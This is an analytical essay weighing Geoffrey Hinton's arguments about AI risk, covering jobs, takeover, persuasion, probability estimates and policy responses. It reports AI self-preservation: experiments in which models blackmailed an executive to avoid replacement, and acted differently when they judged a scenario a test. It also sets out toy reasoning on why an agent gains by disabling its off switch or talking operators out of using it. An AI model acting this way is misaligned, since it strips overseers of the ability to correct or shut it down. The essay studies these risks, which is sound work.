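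Hinton's longer-term argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Machines replaced physical strength during the Industrial Revolution, and people moved to jobs that needed intelligence. Once machines replace that too, he asked Nicholas Thompson in 2025, "what else have we got?" At Collision, Thompson raised the economists' usual reply, that technology changes jobs without eliminating work. Hinton said that superintelligence would be a new situation. If machines could do every kind of work better and more cheaply, past recoveries would be a poor guide. But that claim is about a future technology, and it helps little in predicting how chatbots will affect employment over the next five years.

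He also expects the gains to make the rich richer and the poor poorer, and thinks wider inequality makes a society more violent. Thompson countered with research in which AI helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. Both could be right, because that research compares workers with one another, while Hinton worries mostly about the split between workers and the people who own the machines.

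### Why an AI system might seek control

The argument about loss of control starts from the premise that AI will become smarter than people. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects that premise for current designs. In 2025, Thompson relayed LeCun's view that language models learn mostly from text, have no model of the world and can't plan. Hinton replied that they were improving in all these areas, and AI's mathematical results from late 2026 mostly support him on reasoning.

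Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful objection in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Taking control of a society would be about as open-ended as a task can get. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. That argument is persuasive about jobs, as the example of the radiologists shows, but less reassuring about takeover, because a system that broke into computers or deceived its operators wouldn't have to wait for organisations to change.

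Hinton agrees that intelligence alone doesn't make a system want to take over. He told the EmTech audience that evolution gave people goals they can't turn off, such as eating and avoiding injury, and that digital intelligences have no such goals because they didn't evolve. He worries about subgoals. An agent that has to get someone from Switzerland to North America must first get them to an airport, so a useful agent needs to be able to set its own subgoals. According to Brown, Hinton thinks such a system will "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal". He was still making the argument in September 2026, when *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

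An agent's goal hardly affects whether it benefits from disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and not finishing at 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. If disabling the switch is certain to work and the effort subtracts 0.02, disabling it is worth 0.98. The calculation is the same whether the task is booking a flight or curing a disease.

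LeCun answers that engineers choose the goals and can choose safe ones. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed agents that plan to minimise a cost, part of which the designers fix so that learning cannot alter it. In the example, a fixed penalty of 0.5 for touching the switch makes disabling it worth only 0.48, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the agent could instead talk its operator out of using the switch, at a loss of 0.03, that would be worth 0.97 and incur no penalty. The designers would have to penalise every such route, including those they hadn't thought of. Hinton made a similar point at EmTech, saying that if a two-year-old made rules for what his father may do, the father could probably obey them and still get his way.

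LeCun's proposal also assumes that engineers can write down the goal. They don't do this for language models, whose tendencies come from training on huge amounts of text and feedback. This weakens his reply, but it also weakens the arithmetic, because nobody builds these models to maximise a number as the imaginary agent does. Experiments are needed to find out whether they resist being switched off.

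Hinton's favourite evidence is a model that blackmailed an engineer. "It wasn't trained to do that," he told Thompson. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Each model controlled a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive who planned to replace the model that afternoon was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Blackmail almost entirely disappeared when the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's.

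The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to act, so these percentages don't show how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Hinton's explanation is also incomplete. He says the model wanted to survive because it couldn't achieve its goals if someone turned it off, but some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. They may have been following familiar stories about threatened machines, which would still be dangerous but isn't the reasoning about subgoals that Hinton describes.

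### Persuasion and the off switch

An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem, is willing to use the switch and can reach every copy of the system. Hinton thinks a much smarter system could defeat it by manipulating the people involved, having learned how from every novel and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He compares them to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether he wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise he could refuse both. Hinton also points out that someone who can manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington" without going there.

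The comparison with a toddler exaggerates the power of intelligence alone, because the parent also buys the food, is much bigger and has the child's trust. But con artists regularly fool people cleverer than themselves, so a system might not need to be far above human level to manipulate someone.

There is now good experimental evidence that chatbots can change people's opinions. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates that weren't tied. Without these facts, its advantage over people was too small to distinguish from chance.

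*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports a much larger set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations with a model that used the most persuasive combination of methods moved them by an average of about 16 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%. Using participants' personal information added very little, in contrast to Salvi's result. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

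Sixteen points is a large effect for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part and had nothing to lose by changing their answer. An engineer guarding an off switch has good reasons not to give way, and colleagues to consult. But a system might need to persuade only one person. If it has a 1% chance with each of 100 people who could help it, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Any of the others might report it, though. These experiments make persuasion a credible way around an off switch, but they didn't test anything like that situation.

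AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which also protects people. Hinton accepts this but doubts it will last. He said at EmTech that digital intelligence might keep people around "to keep the power stations running", but after that, "maybe not".

The most useful outside assessment of 2026 systems comes from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. In its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far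 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. In the earlier example, suppose an attempt to disable the switch succeeds only 30% of the time, and someone shuts the agent down if it fails. The attempt is then worth 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, less than the 0.9 from leaving the switch alone. A weak system with bad aims would therefore have reason to behave well, and we couldn't tell from its record what it would do once its chance of success reached 95%.

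### How likely Hinton thinks it is

Hinton has given several estimates of how likely AI is to take over. In October 2023 he told an audience at the University of Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over". The Spectator Australia quotes him as arguing, in what he calls a sloppy summary of Pascal, that someone who faces two possibilities and understands very little about them should say 50%. He told METR in a Q&A that he was inclined to say 50%, but lowered this to between 10% and 20% because other people thought they had some clue.

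The argument for 50% doesn't work very well, because it depends on how the possibilities are counted. If AI might stay under control, take over and look after people, or take over and kill them, the same rule gives extinction a probability of one in three. The lower figure is at least partly a response to other people's opinions. In June 2025 Hinton told Bartlett that 10% to 20% was "just gut", based on the thought that people are still making these systems and are "pretty ingenious". He placed it between the views of LeCun, who thinks people will build AI to be obedient, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. A month later he agreed with Thompson's figure of about 20% within 20 years.

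In September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% seemed a fairly reasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knew how to work it out. 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, reported the interview. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Hinton's figure is lower than his earlier 20% but covers a shorter period. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance over 20 years is a 10.6% chance over ten (1 − √0.8 ≈ 0.106). His view of the timing had changed, and he now thought the danger might be ten years away or less.

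That same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions that AI would destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and not based on science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Hinton answered him in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang has a point about the numbers, which Hinton himself calls gut feelings, though Huang also has a commercial interest in selling chips. But without a sound way to estimate the risk, nobody can justify calling it negligible.

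## What Hinton asks of governments, companies and researchers

Hinton spends less than seven minutes of the Toronto video on his requests. About three of those minutes concern governments, and the rest cover large technology companies and advice to young researchers. Brown reports that Hinton told the EmTech audience that spring that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" but didn't. At the time, he mostly wanted more research. By late 2025 he was also asking for a ban on superintelligence, and for AI that would look after people as a mother looks after her baby.

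### Cooperation between governments

Hinton hopes that fear of a common danger will bring governments together, as the Cold War powers cooperated to prevent a global nuclear war. "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," he told On the Media. He told PBS that the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans would all hate to lose control to a superintelligence, and he thinks they should therefore be able to cooperate against it.

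He expected less cooperation on dangers that benefit somebody, such as fake videos. He wants governments to treat these like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and doesn't say so. But he told PBS that some politicians "would like to lose democracy". China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so governments evidently can want labels for reasons other than protecting elections.

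Hinton is right that countries share an interest in avoiding an AI takeover, but they may still race to develop AI. Suppose two countries each value a takeover at −100, and each country that races adds 5 percentage points to the risk of one. A lead is worth 8 to the country that has it and −8 to the other, and if both race, neither gets a lead. Each country is then better off by 3 if it races, whatever the other does, but if both race, each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had.

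Suppose a country that races alone gains 8 points at the other's expense, and each country that races adds 5 points of risk for both. Racing alone then gives 8 − 5 = 3, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the other country is already racing, joining in gives −10 and holding back gives −5 − 8 = −13. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up at −10. If racing adds 10 points of risk instead of 5, racing alone gives −2, and joining a race gives −20, compared with −18 for holding back. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

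Hinton's argument therefore depends on whether governments think the danger of racing outweighs what they expect to gain from a lead. He admits the gains are much larger than they were for nuclear weapons. He told METR that stopping AI development might be rational, but there was no chance of it because AI has so many good uses, whereas atom bombs had very few.

The Cold War is also only partly reassuring as a precedent. The nuclear powers avoided a war, but by the mid-1980s they had built about 70,000 warheads. The world could survive that arms race because warheads do nothing until someone launches them, whereas superintelligence, if Hinton is right, would be dangerous as soon as it was built.

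Compliance would also be harder to check. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running chatbots, and a spy can copy the finished weights. It would help inspectors that few factories make the most advanced chips and that large data centres are hard to hide, but they would still need to find out what the chips were being used for.

Britain has made a proposal close to Hinton's. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts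 could check the developers' work. The compact would also aim to direct AI towards science and medicine and keep it from people who would misuse it.

Governments could sign the promise to step in without having any way to keep it. The Straits Times' "Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action" (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The institute has no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems. Incident reports and outside checks are less ambitious but much easier to verify, and they are probably the more valuable part of the plan. Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so he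 is asking other countries to accept principles that Britain has not yet made law.

### Experiments on control

Hinton told PBS that it would mainly be up to researchers in the companies to work out how to control a superintelligence, and that they should do "lots of little experiments" before the systems are out of control. He doesn't expect governments to work it out, and he doesn't trust philosophers to do it by speculation. He says anyone who has written a program knows that running it quickly shows them something they had misunderstood.

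He wants governments to make sure companies do enough of this work. At Collision, according to the University of Toronto, he said the government "could maybe encourage" companies to put comparable resources into it. When he accepted a medal from University College Dublin the next year, he said governments should force them to do so.

Companies now do many more such experiments, including the blackmail tests described earlier, but a good result is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and the blackmail results are a reason to doubt that.

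American states have mostly asked for disclosure. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

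Illinois has gone further with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) that no other state had required this.

None of these laws sets how much a company must spend on studying how to control AI, which is the requirement Hinton wanted. Audits could come closest, because an auditor can ask which experiments a company ran and what it did about the results. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own published framework, a company can pass by promising very little in it.

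### What competition does to companies

Hinton thinks competition makes it hard for companies to stay cautious. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that Google had been a "proper steward" of its AI, careful not to release anything harmful, until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. This threatened Google's main business, so Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Hinton thinks this is how companies behave under capitalism.

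His other example, OpenAI, is weaker. Early in 2024 he said that the company had been "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won", as IT World Canada reports. OpenAI's non-profit board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. But the board said it dismissed Altman because he hadn't been candid with it, and it didn't mention a dispute about safety. The episode does show that a board with legal control of a company can lose to its staff and investors, which is worrying whatever the dispute was about.

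Hinton has spoken more harshly about AI companies since the 2023 interview. In 2025 he compared their resistance to regulation with that of oil companies (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). He told Fortune that for the companies' owners, "what's driving the research is short-term profits".

In 2024, Hinton said the most important regulation would be to stop companies from publishing the weights of big models. He compared publishing them to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops, because criminals can retrain a model once they have its weights. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies have published large models anyway. A ban would hinder many of the control experiments that Hinton wants, because academics need the weights to run them. It makes most sense for the few models that could do serious damage.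 His argument is hard to dispute for those models, because nobody can recall weights after publishing them.

Anthropic has since tried slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the details. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights. No incident prompted it. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

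The delay seems to reduce the danger very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

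Hinton was therefore wrong if he meant that no company would ever slow down by itself, but the delay does little to weaken his broader point about competition. Amodei also wants laws that would bind everyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main proposals, which include outside audits, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These go well beyond what Hinton asked of governments in 2023.

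### Ninety-nine to one

In *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton advises young researchers to compare how many people are making AI better with how many are trying to keep it under control, and then ask, "Where could you make the most impact?" At Collision six days later, he said 99 very smart people were making AI better for every one trying to keep it under control.

If those numbers are right, one more person working on improving AI adds about 1% to that effort, while one more working on control doubles the effort there. This is a reason to work on control only if that work is reasonably productive. Doubling the effort may achieve little if nobody knows how to approach the problem, although easy discoveries are most likely to remain in a neglected field.

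Hinton's 99-to-1 ratio is an impression. He applied it to the split of money on PBS, to people at Collision, and to corporate investment in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). It is unlikely that all three splits were 99 to 1 and that the ratio stayed the same from 2023 to 2026.

The ratio depends on what is counted. Stephen McAleese estimated in "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025" that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research. At 99 to 1, some 109,000 people would be improving AI, which is plausible if AI engineers everywhere are included. If only people building the most advanced models are included, and there are 10,000 of them, the ratio is about 9 to 1. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted papers instead, and found that about 2% of AI research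 from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety.

Neither count measures computing power, where the imbalance may be greatest. In 2023, Hinton wanted something like half the money to go to safety, and by April 2025 he was asking for about a third of companies' computing power. CBS News asked the leading companies how much of their computing power they used for safety research, and none gave a figure. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety. Moving researchers is closer to what Hinton asked for than the delay is.

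In January 2026 the University of Toronto announced a US$700,000 gift to support Hinton's AI safety work from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The gift pays for his public advocacy, so it won't directly add any safety researchers to his ratio. When it was announced, Hinton complained that philanthropists were funding most AI safety work.

### From "unrealistic" to a ban

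In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton didn't sign, and told PBS that the idea was "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way of getting media attention. That May he signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At Collision he said, "Progress in AI is inevitable, and is probably good" (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’*).

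By October 2025 Hinton was willing to ask for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names him among the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised. The statement calls for the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures.

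This is less of a reversal than it looks. The pause letter would have stopped work on the next generation of chatbots, whereas the statement would not affect medical AI or most other useful systems. Hinton had also told The New York Times in 2023 that companies shouldn't scale up further until they knew whether they could control the results (quoted in Fortune, 2023). But his old objection still applies, because the competition that made a six-month pause unrealistic would make an indefinite ban even harder. Developers may not know that they are building a superintelligence until they are close to having one. The condition of scientific consensus would also be hard to meet, since Hinton and LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years.

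### AI as a mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said companies should stop trying to dominate AI and instead build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby. His reason, as reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with "maternal instincts"* (Rogelberg, 2025), is that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

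Hinton had already raised the idea in the Toronto interview, where he hoped that people could keep AI systems "caring much more about people than they care about themselves" and added, "But maybe not." At the time, though, he liked to imagine AI as a brilliant assistant who was happy to work for a stupid boss. In his newer image of AI with maternal instincts, people are no longer in charge. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he expects technology leaders to resist it for that reason.

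Entrepreneur reports that Hinton doesn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Mothers evolved it over millions of years because their babies carry their genes, and language model training has no obvious equivalent. Training can reward a model for sounding caring, but the model would earn the same reward whether or not it cared.

An AI that cares about people might still disable its off switch. In the earlier example, disabling the switch helped an agent whatever its task was. An agent whose task is looking after people can't do that once it is switched off, and a devoted mother doesn't let a toddler decide when she should stop. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, objected to the framing that week, telling CNN that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

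Hinton has an answer to the worry that a superintelligence would rewrite its own values. TMTPost reports his view that most mothers wouldn't turn off their maternal instinct even if they could, because they know their children would suffer. That is a good argument if the AI's instinct is right to begin with, but the same reasoning suggests that an AI would also keep an instinct that was slightly wrong, such as caring about people seeming happy rather than being happy.

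Hinton says only that most of the AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct, so they would have to deal with any that lost it. In 2023 he told the Collision audience that he wasn't convinced a good AI could stop a bad one. By January 2026 he said that only another superintelligence could deal with a rogue one. He hasn't explained why he changed his mind, and the maternal proposal depends on the later view being right.

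GZERO Media (2025) presents the proposal as one of the few areas where governments might cooperate. A country would have good reason to share a way of making AI care about people, since it would be safer if its rivals used it. But an AI that reliably acts in people's interests would also be a better product, so companies might want to keep the method to themselves.
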